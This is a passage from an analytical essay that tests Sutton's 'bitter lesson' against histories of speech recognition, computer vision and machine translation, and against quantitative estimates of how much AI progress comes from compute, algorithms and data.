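The probabilities added a way to learn from recordings. A procedure called expectation–maximisation starts with rough values of $a$ and $b$, estimates which states probably produced each moment of a recording, changes the values to fit those estimates, and repeats. More recordings give better values without anyone having to write another rule.

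The approach was controversial. According to Huang and colleagues, linguists knew that a grammar this simple could not capture any natural language, and AI researchers doubted that such a model could represent higher-level knowledge. Huang and colleagues answer that a hidden Markov model is an approximation and need not be a theory of language, and that the designer can add a state for any past fact that affects what comes next. People therefore still decided what the states stood for, and training set the parameters.

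Sphinx, which Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1987, was the first system to accurately recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from any speaker. It got about 96% of words right under a restrictive grammar. Its developers combined statistical learning with detailed models of speech sounds. The same group had tried to engineer robust speech features by hand, but only the statistical system succeeded. Sphinx's successor had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

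These recognisers depended on a hand-designed feature, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A program computes them in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures how much energy each window has at each frequency.
2. It adds up the energy in a few dozen bands spaced according to human hearing. A common formula for this spacing, the mel scale, is $m=2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$, where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. On this scale the step from 100 to 200 hertz is more than five times as large as the step from 4,000 to 4,100.
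3. It takes the logarithm of each band, because people hear loudness roughly in ratios.
4. It applies a cosine transform and keeps only the first dozen or so numbers, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum.

The fourth step, the cosine transform, was included to suit the model. Before 2010, $b_j$ was usually a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves. The form of this mixture that needs less computation works best when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated, and the cosine transform makes them so. Huang and colleagues note that such changes improved recognition for decades even though they discarded information about the sound.

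Researchers could plan for the long term while designing for the computers they had. Baker's company, Dragon Systems, spent 15 years on its dictation program NaturallySpeaking. The company's stated mission was to build the best recogniser that could run in real time on the current generation of desktop computers. Huang and colleagues credit the program's success more to simplified algorithms with a good ratio of cost to performance than to lower error rates. Sutton blames researchers for treating the available computer as fixed, but Dragon Systems updated its target whenever a better machine came out.

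### Deep networks and the filter that stayed

Deep networks entered speech recognition by replacing one component. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft kept a conventional recogniser's hidden Markov model but replaced its Gaussian mixtures with a neural network, which estimated the state each moment of sound belonged to. On recorded telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5% when both versions were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. A recogniser with Gaussian mixtures needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. Because only one component changed, this is much better evidence than the 1976 contest. It also shows that a different learning method can reduce errors without more training data, whereas Sutton's essay stresses more computation and larger training sets.

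The network's output classes were groups of hidden Markov states that speech researchers had worked out years before. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the new systems could use decades of older technology directly. The inputs became simpler. A neural network can handle correlated inputs, so the cosine transform was no longer needed, and researchers went back to plain spectrograms and filter banks. The most common choice is the log-mel spectrogram, which is the output of the first three steps above. Later systems also dropped the hidden Markov model and trained a single network to turn sound into text.

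Networks can also do without the spectrogram. In *the bitter lesson six years on*, Nottingham treats wav2vec 2.0, a 2020 system from Facebook, as the end of the hand-designed pipeline, because its first layers learn their own representation from the raw waveform. Yet OpenAI's Whisper used log-mel spectrograms in 2022, and so did prominent recognisers of 2025, including Nvidia's Canary and Mistral's Voxtral. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in late 2025 and covering more than 1,600 languages, is a large exception that works from the waveform, as wav2vec 2.0 does.

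A component whose design rests on how people hear, and which anyone who knows some signal processing can explain, is still widely used half a century after the DARPA contest. It has probably lasted because it does so little. It discards detail that listeners mostly ignore, needs little computation, and has no built-in assumptions about which language the speaker is using or where one phoneme stops. The components that networks displaced, such as pronunciation graphs and sound templates, did have such assumptions built in.

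### Edges, SIFT and ImageNet

Vision researchers also began with features. An edge detector looks for places where brightness changes sharply. A classic one multiplies each 3-by-3 patch of an image by nine fixed numbers and adds up the results:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The positive and negative terms cancel on a patch of even brightness, and their sum is large where the left side is dark and the right side bright. Early programs joined such points into outlines and compared them with models of objects, such as generalised cylinders, the shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis. This works for a mug on a plain table, but in a photograph of a street, shadows and textures produce edges everywhere, and real outlines disappear where an object is as bright as its background.

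SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes an image by its distinctive points rather than by outlines. It blurs the image by different amounts, subtracts neighbouring versions from one another, and keeps the points that stand out. For each point, it finds the main direction in which brightness changes and measures everything else relative to that direction, so that rotating the picture makes no difference. It then divides the surrounding patch into a 4-by-4 grid and measures how much of the brightness change in each cell points in each of eight directions. This produces a list of 128 numbers that stays nearly the same when the object is closer, rotated or differently lit. There is a stated reason for each step. By 2010, strong image classifiers collected thousands of these descriptions from a picture, summarised them statistically, and passed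 the summary to a simple trained classifier. These systems, which deep learning later outperformed, used learning only in that last stage.

Hand-designed features lost to a learned model in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A program was right if the correct label was among its five guesses. The runner-up, which combined SIFT with three other hand-designed descriptors, had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet, a convolutional network from the University of Toronto, had 15.3%, but that entry had used additional ImageNet pictures for part of its training. The team's other entry used only the supplied images and reached 16.4%, which is a fairer comparison with the runner-up. The gap of almost ten points is still far larger than any gain from refining descriptors in the preceding year or two.

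KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) finds little difference between the architectures of AlexNet and LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from the 1990s. AlexNet had five convolutional layers and eight layers in total, compared with three and seven in LeNet-5. The article credits the breakthrough to graphics chips, which made it practical to train a network of AlexNet's size, and to the size and quality of the ImageNet collection, which Fei-Fei Li and her lab had assembled.

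This supports Sutton on the importance of compute. But the network that benefited from the compute was built around convolution, the designed form of weight sharing that Le Cun and colleagues had used to read zip codes. The edge detector also used convolution, sliding nine fixed numbers across an image. The first layer of AlexNet does the same with larger grids of numbers, but those numbers were learned in training. The Toronto team found that many of the 96 first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, and others to patches of colour. Sutton writes that vision researchers have discarded the search for edges, but it would be more accurate to say that they stopped specifying it by hand and that the networks learned to detect edges because doing so was useful.

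AlexNet also kept other pieces of human knowledge. Its developers trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the training pictures because they knew that a mirrored picture of a dog still shows a dog. Nottingham notes that vision transformers, which build in much less about how images are laid out, later overtook convolutional networks after training on more than 300 million images. But in the strongest vision system available in 2012, people had chosen the form of the feature detectors and left their content to training.

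### Translation by rule, by counting and by network

A rule-based translation program needs dictionaries, a grammar of each language and rules for converting one language into the other. To turn "I like apples" into the Spanish "me gustan las manzanas", it has to find the verb, make the apples the subject and the person who likes them an indirect object, add an article, and make the verb plural. A linguist can read every rule, but the rules interact, common words have many senses, and a new language pair requires redoing much of the work.

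Statistical translation replaced the rules with counting. IBM researchers set out the method around 1990, using the same equation as in speech. For a foreign sentence $x$, the program looks for the English sentence $y$ that makes $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$ largest. The second factor, the translation model, comes from texts that exist in both languages. The first, the language model, says how plausible $y$ is as English, and any English text will do to train it. In its simplest form it counts short runs of words:

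$$P(\text{apples}\mid\text{I like})=\frac{\text{count}(\text{I like apples})}{\text{count}(\text{I like})}$$

Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *First Tragedy, then Parse*, describe the moment when the field learned how far this could go. In 2005 Franz Och, who had helped to invent statistical translation and had then joined Google, gave a talk that ended with a bar chart. It showed the accuracy of Google's system against the number of words it had trained on. Every doubling of the data added about the same amount:

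$$\text{score}\approx a+b\log_2 N$$

Here $N$ is the number of training words, and $b$ is the gain from one doubling. The system in the last bar used well over a trillion words and more than a thousand processor cores, and it beat the previous best by a margin people had thought impossible. One of the paper's co-authors was in the audience and remembers researchers realising within about a minute that years of their work no longer mattered. Two years later, Google's language model used two trillion words.

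The formula also shows why such progress slows down. Ten equal steps take about a thousand times the data, and the eleventh requires adding as much data as all the previous steps combined. Saphra and colleagues report that once Google had caught up with the available hardware, further gains meant paying twice as much or waiting for prices to halve. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the annual contest in translation into English because it had a very efficient program for storing and querying language models, which people had designed carefully but which contained no linguistics.

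Many researchers tried to add syntax and meaning to statistical translation. These additions often helped on small data sets, and Google would then test them at full scale. But in its final form, Google's statistical system was still a lookup table of phrases, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that a decade of such work produced no lasting invention based on syntax or semantics. This history is the closest in this section to Sutton's pattern, because the same ideas were tried at two scales, and the built-in knowledge helped at the smaller scale but was dropped at the larger one.

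The result may be slightly exaggerated because researchers scored translations mainly with BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words a translation shares with one written by a person. Saphra and colleagues point out that researchers noticed early on that a phrase-based measure might favour phrase-based systems. A system that got the grammar right with different words would have received little credit. Still, neural networks without any grammar soon beat the phrase tables, both on BLEU and in human judgements.

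Neural translation had existed on a small scale since at least 1997, but it became practical only when researchers adapted graphics chips to train networks. An encoder network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder network writes the translation one word at a time. A mechanism called attention lets the decoder weigh all the source words again before each new word. No one has to specify that "gustan" corresponds to "like", because training adjusts the weights until the output is right. Neural systems swept the annual contests within two years, and Google switched to neural translation in 2016. In Google's own test on simple isolated sentences, in which people compared the outputs side by side, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based one.

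Large language models, which train on text of all kinds, then learned translation as one skill among many. In the 2024 edition of the main translation contest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, was among the winners for most language pairs. The designed parts that remain in such models are general ones: attention, the transformer built from it, and the tokeniser, a separate program that cuts text into frequent fragments before it reaches the model.

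In translation, human effort moved to the data. Saphra and colleagues list some of the collections that people had to build, including a corpus of Haitian Creole that volunteers and researchers put together quickly after the 2010 earthquake. Most of the world's 7,000 or so languages still have too little text. The same shift happened in speech recognition, where public bodies spent years recording and transcribing speech. Huang and colleagues write that for most real applications, nothing beats a massive body of text that matches the task.

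### Do language models fit the lesson?

If human knowledge now enters language models through their data, it is unclear whether the models support Sutton's argument or are a new version of what he was arguing against. Many developers cite his essay as a reason to scale them up. Sutton was doubtful when Patel interviewed him in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*). He said that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He called them in some ways a classic case of the lesson, because adding more human knowledge improves them and feels good. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

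Sutton also objects that a language model learns what a person would say next, but once in use it gets no feedback from this set-up on whether what it said was right. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides a standard for correcting what the system believes. Patel replied that learning from text and learning from rewards can be combined. A model trained on human text gets enough answers right to be able to learn from rewards, and models trained in this way had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that mathematics gives a system a real goal, but thinks the physical world is different because the consequences of an action there have to be learned. He agreed that there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but added that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached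 to it.

The word "always" is too strong. In Go, AlphaGo Master started from human games and finished only 327 Elo points behind the best self-taught version, while far outplaying all professionals. In speech, deep networks made their first large gains inside hidden Markov recognisers, and researchers then discarded those recognisers without much difficulty.

Rogers argues that scaling up language models increased the field's dependence on human work. Unlike self-play data, text exists only if people write it, so developers have to take what is available, and its quality depends on the writers' incentives. If Sutton's lesson is correct, Rogers says, this dependence ought to be a critical weakness. Sutton would agree, and concludes that the field should turn to learning from experience. Rogers concludes that the dependence is unavoidable, because when human knowledge is a large part of what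 a system has to model, people will always have to supply it. The sensible response, in Rogers's view, is to give them credit and a reason to contribute. Learning from experience also has drawbacks outside a simulator, since customers would suffer from the errors of a customer-service program that learned by trial and error.

Andrew Trask's objection in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* concerns the computation needed to learn without human writing. He agrees with Sutton that animals do not learn by imitating text, but argues that human writing is the compressed result of evolution and culture. Learning everything again from nothing might take more than $10^{50}$ operations, counting the neural activity of every organism in our evolutionary history. Current models take about $10^{26}$. If the price of computation halved every two years, it would take about 160 years to fall by the missing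 factor of $10^{24}$.

The figure works better as an illustration than as an estimate, because evolution was not a search for intelligence and nobody has to repeat its failures. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered in days much of what people had learned about Go over many centuries, although Go is the easiest kind of case because its rules are exact. But Trask's argument holds even if only a small part of the gap is real. If text saves a factor of a million, a developer who refuses to use it is at a hopeless disadvantage for about forty years.

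In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and that he seems hostile to prior knowledge only because everyone else has neglected learning. He does not expect every future machine to start from nothing, because once one agent has learned something, people will copy it and let the copy continue learning. The copies would not have to repeat the earlier learning, but the first agent would still have to do it. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of his new company, concedes more than Sutton did in 2025. He would accept any amount of prior training on human data, provided the system keeps learning afterwards.

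Sutton now calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed an enormous increase in the use of computation but will eventually be held back by the finite size of the internet. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the skilful use of language at perhaps a quarter of intelligence. In an interview by 金 (2026), *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, he was somewhat disappointed that the field had focused on human data for the past eight years, after AlphaZero had shown what self-generated experience could do.

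Developers usually respond to the shortage of text with synthetic data, which is text that models write to train other models. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is a big mistake because the world is far more complicated than any program that imitates it. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix...* contrasts this view with what laboratories are doing. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens (word fragments), and Nvidia has released a synthetic collection of about 10 trillion. Models get worse when they train repeatedly on only their own output, but other researchers found no such collapse when synthetic text was added to human text instead of replacing it. The Next Web also observes that much of this data is mathematics and code, where a program can check the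 answers. Sutton's objection is weakest for such data, which is closer to AlphaGo Zero's games than to human writing.

The remaining dispute is over whether systems that learn from experience will make human text unnecessary as a foundation. Sutton predicts that they will, and Rogers and Trask predict that they won't. Neither prediction has been tested yet, because the leading models of 2026 start from human text and then learn from rewards, the combination Patel described.

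### Human knowledge that people cannot read

For the question of understood components, where human knowledge ended up matters more than whether it won. Harpy had a graph of the possible pronunciations of "please". If the system kept missing one of them, an engineer could find the graph, see that the pronunciation was absent, and add it. A language model also has a great deal of information about how people say "please", all of it from people, but that information is mostly illegible, and there is no such place to look for it.

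Machine translation lost its hand-written knowledge when counting replaced rules, but it lost most of its legibility a decade or more later, when networks replaced tables. A statistical translation system contained no grammar or other knowledge from linguists. When it produced a strange translation, though, an engineer could look up the phrases it had used, with their counts, and often trace them to particular documents. Nobody could survey a whole table made from two trillion words, so people understood single entries and the procedure, as with Deep Blue's 8,000 features. Even so, this is evidence that people can understand components that have no built-in task knowledge.

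According to Rogers, a few patterns in language are very common and an enormous number are rare. Almost any large sample of text covers the common ones, so developers don't need to define them, but they don't know which of the rare ones the model has learned. When it fails, they add data for that failure and wait for the next one. People who wrote rules covered far less of the language, but they could list what they had covered. Sutton, who favors learned methods, makes a related complaint. He says people keep the knowledge in a language model correct by spending a long time correcting it after the main training and then freezing it.

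None of the error rates in these histories isolates how much accuracy is lost by keeping a component understandable. In the 2011 speech experiment, keeping the older component, a Gaussian mixture, would have meant nearly nine more wrong words in every hundred, but the mixture consists of thousands of averages and variances set by training and is hardly easier to understand than a network. The ImageNet gap comes closer, since people can explain each step of SIFT, but the two entries also differed in almost everything else, and neither had a classifier that anyone could understand. The log-mel spectrogram is the best example here of an understood component that persisted in competition with a learned one. Developers have had a working alternative since 2020 and many have kept the spectrogram, which suggests that using an understood component at the input to a large network sacrifices almost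 nothing. The benefit is also small, because everything difficult about recognising speech happens deeper in the network.

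## How much of the progress compute explains, and when built-in knowledge becomes a cost

Case histories show which systems won, but rarely how much of the improvement came from faster machines. We can estimate that share from statistics covering several decades, though the estimate depends heavily on how people divide the credit between machines and programs. Even if compute explains most of the progress, built-in knowledge can still help. A chess program can gain 1,000 Elo points from faster hardware and another 200 from good hand-written rules.

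### Performance against compute in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Their chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ones from the World Computer Chess Championship. In each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The line for chess is

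$$\text{Elo}\approx 1{,}078+242\,\log_{10}C$$

where $C$ is the number of positions the program examines per second. Each tenfold increase in $C$ goes with 242 more Elo points. The Deep Blue team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning its hardware.

| Field | Data points | Change per tenfold compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes between successive data points |
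|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | +242 Elo | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | +246 Elo | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | −0.33 °F error | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 5 | +6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | +43 percentage points of successful wells | 85% | 18% |

The logarithmic relationship fits Sutton's explanation well. If each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, steady progress is affordable only while compute keeps getting cheaper.

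The percentages are harder to interpret because they measure the correlation between two things that both rose for decades. In the chess data, the calendar year alone explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so anything else that improved steadily, such as search methods or hand-written evaluation, would also have correlated with Elo. Thompson and colleagues checked for this by comparing changes between successive data points instead of levels. In chess, the gain from a tenfold increase in compute dropped to 93 Elo, and compute explained 3% of the variation. They point out that this is a severe test because it leaves no time for programmers to adapt to a new machine.

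Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on other evidence. Engineers in these fields run experiments, such as letting a weather forecast run for twice the permitted time to see whether it improves, and use the results to justify buying computers. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on such machines. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of the progress. The protein-folding line is based on five programs, two of which are successive versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold that differed in much more than compute. In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power and "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

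### New chess programs on old computers

Running a new program on an old computer separates the effects of better software and faster hardware more directly. Thompson and colleagues cite a result that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary PC from 1994. The result comes from *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020). Hippke took Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation, played 10,000 games between it, slowed-down copies of it and older programs, and then worked out which historical processors matched each speed.

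*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the work using measured speeds for Stockfish on old PCs, and moved the date to about 1997. By that estimate, Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer in the same year that Deep Blue beat him on a supercomputer. PC programs of the time did not play that well until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years.

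The second study also shows why hardware alone can't account for the 242-point figure. Stockfish 8 gained 813 Elo from an eightfold increase in positions searched at the bottom of the range, but only 62 at the top, where the historical line predicts 219. Any one program gains less and less as computers get faster. The historical line stayed straight because programmers kept replacing their programs with ones that suited the new machines. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, therefore divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. A regression on compute attributes most of the third kind of progress to hardware.

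For a more recent period, Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good PC became about eight times faster over those years. That speed-up closed 30 to 50% of the gap between the two versions, depending on the rating list used, and the old version needed 32 times the compute to match the new one. The comparison used fast games. Stockfish 13 also has a learned evaluation, so "software" here includes a component that a computer trained.

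### A 200-point head start

Suppose now that Thompson and colleagues' line is right and that experts add chess rules worth 200 Elo. Compute in chess grew by 38% a year, which is worth

$$242\times\log_{10}1.38\approx 34\text{ Elo a year}$$

A program without the rules will therefore need about six years of hardware progress to match the expert program running on today's computer.

The expert program can run on the new computer too, so the experts did not necessarily waste their time. If the gains from knowledge and hardware add up, the expert program will still be 200 points ahead in six years or sixty. Faster hardware would then make the knowledge a smaller part of the total, but it wouldn't make the knowledge harmful. There are three plausible ways the knowledge could do harm.

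The expert rules may slow the program down. On the same line, halving the number of positions searched per second lowers the rating by 73 Elo, so the program would have to become nearly seven times slower to lose the 200 Elo the rules add. This penalty need not grow with compute. In Hippke's figures it shrinks, because at high speeds Stockfish 8 lost only 14 Elo when its compute was halved. The penalty can become much larger if the rules don't scale with the rest of the program. Suppose they take 1% of the running time on one processor and have to stay on one processor when the rest of the program is spread over 1,000. The program then becomes only about 91 times faster instead of 1,000 times. Being 11 times slower than it could have been lowers its rating by about 250 Elo, which is more than the rules add. This is an example of Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge complicates a method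 and makes it harder to scale.

Building in knowledge can also take up researchers' time. If experts need four years to write rules worth 200 points, and could have gained 80 points a year by improving the search, the project ends up 120 points behind where it could have been. But anyone who inherits the finished rules gains the 200 points without spending those years.

Finally, built-in knowledge can limit performance. An evaluation function that adds up fixed scores for separate features can't represent an advantage that depends on how the features combine, no matter how long people tune the scores. Sutton says that gains from built-in knowledge level off, and he seems to have this kind of harm in mind.

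### When the general system overtakes

A learning curve makes it possible to say when a cap matters. Researchers often describe the error $L$ of a trained system as a function of compute $C$:

$$L(C)=L_0+F\,C^{-g}$$

Here $L_0$ is the error floor, which the system approaches but cannot go below. $F$ is the additional error at one unit of compute, and the scaling exponent $g$ sets how fast that additional error shrinks as compute grows. Built-in knowledge could change any of the three numbers.

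The table compares a general system (floor 0.5, $F=4$, $g=0.2$) with three systems that have built-in knowledge. All three start with half the additional error ($F=2$). The numbers are invented, and the units of compute are arbitrary.

| Compute | General system | Built-in, higher floor (1.0) | Built-in, same floor | Built-in, same floor and better exponent (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
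| 32 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| 1,024 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 32,768 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With the higher floor, the built-in system does better at first and worse later. The curves cross where $1+2C^{-0.2}=0.5+4C^{-0.2}$, so $C^{-0.2}=1/4$ and $C=4^5=1{,}024$. This matches Sutton's account, including his observation that built-in knowledge helps in the short term.

When the floors are equal, the general system never overtakes the one with built-in knowledge. To reach any given error, it needs $(4/2)^{1/0.2}=2^5=32$ times the compute. The difference in error shrinks towards zero as compute grows, which can make the knowledge look irrelevant, but the factor of 32 stays the same and saves more money on larger training runs. If a run costs \$1 million with the built-in knowledge, the general system needs \$32 million to match it, and if the run costs \$100 million, the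 general system needs \$3.2 billion.

If built-in knowledge gives a system a better exponent, the knowledge becomes more valuable with scale. The general system then needs $32\,C^{0.25}$ times as much compute to match it, which is 32 times at $C=1$ and 320 times at $C=10{,}000$. If the general system has the better exponent, it eventually overtakes the built-in one even when their floors are equal. With exponents of 0.25 for the general system and 0.2 for the built-in one, this happens at about a million units of compute.

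We can't tell from most of the historical victories which of these cases applied. Even when the floors are equal and built-in knowledge still saves a factor of 32 in compute, a general system with 100 times the compute wins. KataGo's Go-specific techniques, which saved a factor of 2.6, look like the equal-floor case, at least in Wu's short runs. Syntax in statistical translation, which often helped on small data sets but was dropped at Google's scale, looks more like a higher floor or a worse exponent. Experiments that measure the exponents directly are better evidence than either example.

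### How long is "ultimately"?

Nielsen complains that Sutton says "ultimately" without giving a date, and in these learning curves the date can depend on small differences. If the built-in system has a floor of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the general system overtakes it at 3.2 million units of compute instead of 1,024. For a researcher who has a fixed budget and starts at one unit, with the price of compute halving every two years, the wait goes from 20 years to 43. Budgets are not fixed, though, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the wait goes from about four years to about nine.

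Nobody can keep increasing budgets at that rate indefinitely. Nielsen expects the price of compute to fall more and more slowly, with perhaps another factor of a million or more to come over the next few decades. A factor of a million would be enough to reach the first crossing but not the second. It is also hard to know in advance which crossing applies, because early results are far above either floor and so are weak evidence of where the floor is.

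### Separating algorithms from compute in language models

Researchers have tried to measure algorithmic progress in language models, which they define as the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted learning curves to hundreds of published models. They estimated that models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while the compute used to train them grew about ten-million-fold. They found that changes in scaling exponents contributed almost nothing to the efficiency gain.

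Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changing one component at a time, such as the activation function or the optimiser (the rule for adjusting weights). Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to its successor, the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 on small runs. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the savings from some of the inventions partly overlapped.

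The missing factor of thousands appears to come from scale. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer can compare all the words it has seen directly. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the transformer had a better scaling exponent, so its advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest error to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the gains are:

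- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with early transformers;
- 3.7 times from a better rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text;
- 2.6 times from the improvements whose value does not depend on scale.

Together these make about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest network in these experiments had 29 million weights. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs at large scale than tuning transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by a quarter either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multiples could change a lot.

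If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what people call algorithmic progress is compute growth under another name. Once the transformer existed, its advantage over the LSTM grew with each larger model, without any new idea. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Measured against an LSTM, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it is a constant factor of two, so the yearly growth is zero. The LSTM comparison attributes gains from more compute to algorithms, while the chess regression does the reverse. When an algorithm works better at scale, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between the algorithm and compute.

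Later estimates haven't settled the rate. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 a year in the main training stage, and by factors of 3.5 and 10 across the whole development process. Over five years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to about 240, and a factor of 10 to 100,000. They also cite estimates that efficiency rises by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against relying on agreement between estimates. It discusses three that put the halving time at six to eight months, and argues that two of them concern the efficiency of training and the third the efficiency of running a finished model.

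One recent result is hard to reconcile with rapid gains at fixed compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest benchmark scores developers can expect from a given amount of initial training. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones. The limit kept rising only in mathematics. By contrast, Hooker's essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* gives examples of models with 8 billion weights that outperform older ones with over 170 billion. But a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, because developers can train it on far more text.

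### Better algorithms are not more task knowledge

The inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested contain hardly any knowledge of language, the kind of knowledge Sutton warned against building in. Positional encodings, which mark where each word stands in the text, come closest, but they work for any sequence. The transformer drops the LSTM's assumption that a model must carry all earlier text forward in one summary. The 22,000-fold gain from algorithms therefore doesn't show that built-in human knowledge beats brute force.

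Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. It replaced an earlier rule that researchers had been following, which was wrong partly because it was based on small models. People worked out the new rule deliberately from better measurements, and anyone can understand it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its value increases with scale. The rule reflects an understanding of the training process rather than of language, and that kind of understanding can become more valuable, not less, as compute grows.

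The chess evidence is less clear-cut. Stockfish 8's ten-year lead came from both better search and a better-tuned, hand-written evaluation, and Hippke's experiments don't separate their effects. Christiano adds that developers may have used large computers to discover the knowledge in a modern program, so part of the software gain may come from compute used earlier. Wu's experiments with KataGo, a Go program, are among the few that measured general and task-specific techniques separately, and the general ones saved somewhat more compute.

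*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of the progress compute leaves unexplained comes from better training text, so "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining model designs from 2019 to 2025 with data sets from the same years, and found that most of the improvement came from the data. The oldest data set contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. For UltraFineWeb, a recent data set, researchers started from the whole web and trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also thinks that data quality may account for most of the gains, and that changing some assumptions could move certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

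Some of the progress that compute does not explain comes from human knowledge, but only in the broad sense that includes training text. Even that text is now selected by a trained filter instead of a simple rule that people could state. Very little of the measured progress came from experts building facts about language into a system.

### Methods that suit the hardware

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. She therefore rejects the assumption, made in all these comparisons, that compute is one quantity that any method can use equally well.

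Her main example is the neural network. She dates the invention of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight affects the error, to 1963, and its combination with convolutional networks to 1989. Neural networks still took decades more to be widely accepted. Ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions one after another and fetch data through a narrow channel, so they are poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in a neural network. Graphics chips, designed for video games, happened to do them well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

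Programs built from hand-written rules had a similar advantage earlier. LISP and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logical rules and awkward for neural networks. Hooker doubts that one can separate the long popularity of rule-based AI from the tools that made it convenient. If so, both hand-written rules and the general methods Sutton favors benefited, at different times, from tools that happened to suit them.

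Hooker's argument implies that the falling price of compute has not helped all methods equally. The price fell fastest for particular operations, above all matrix multiplication, so a method that needs other operations has had less compute per dollar. In the earlier example of two systems with equal error floors, built-in knowledge reduces the compute needed by a factor of 32. If the available chips run that system's operations 32 times more slowly, its whole advantage disappears, and anyone who compares only budgets will conclude that the knowledge was worthless. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem by counting operations instead of time or money. In practice the LSTM's disadvantage was larger than their figures suggest, because reading words one after another leaves much of a parallel chip idle.

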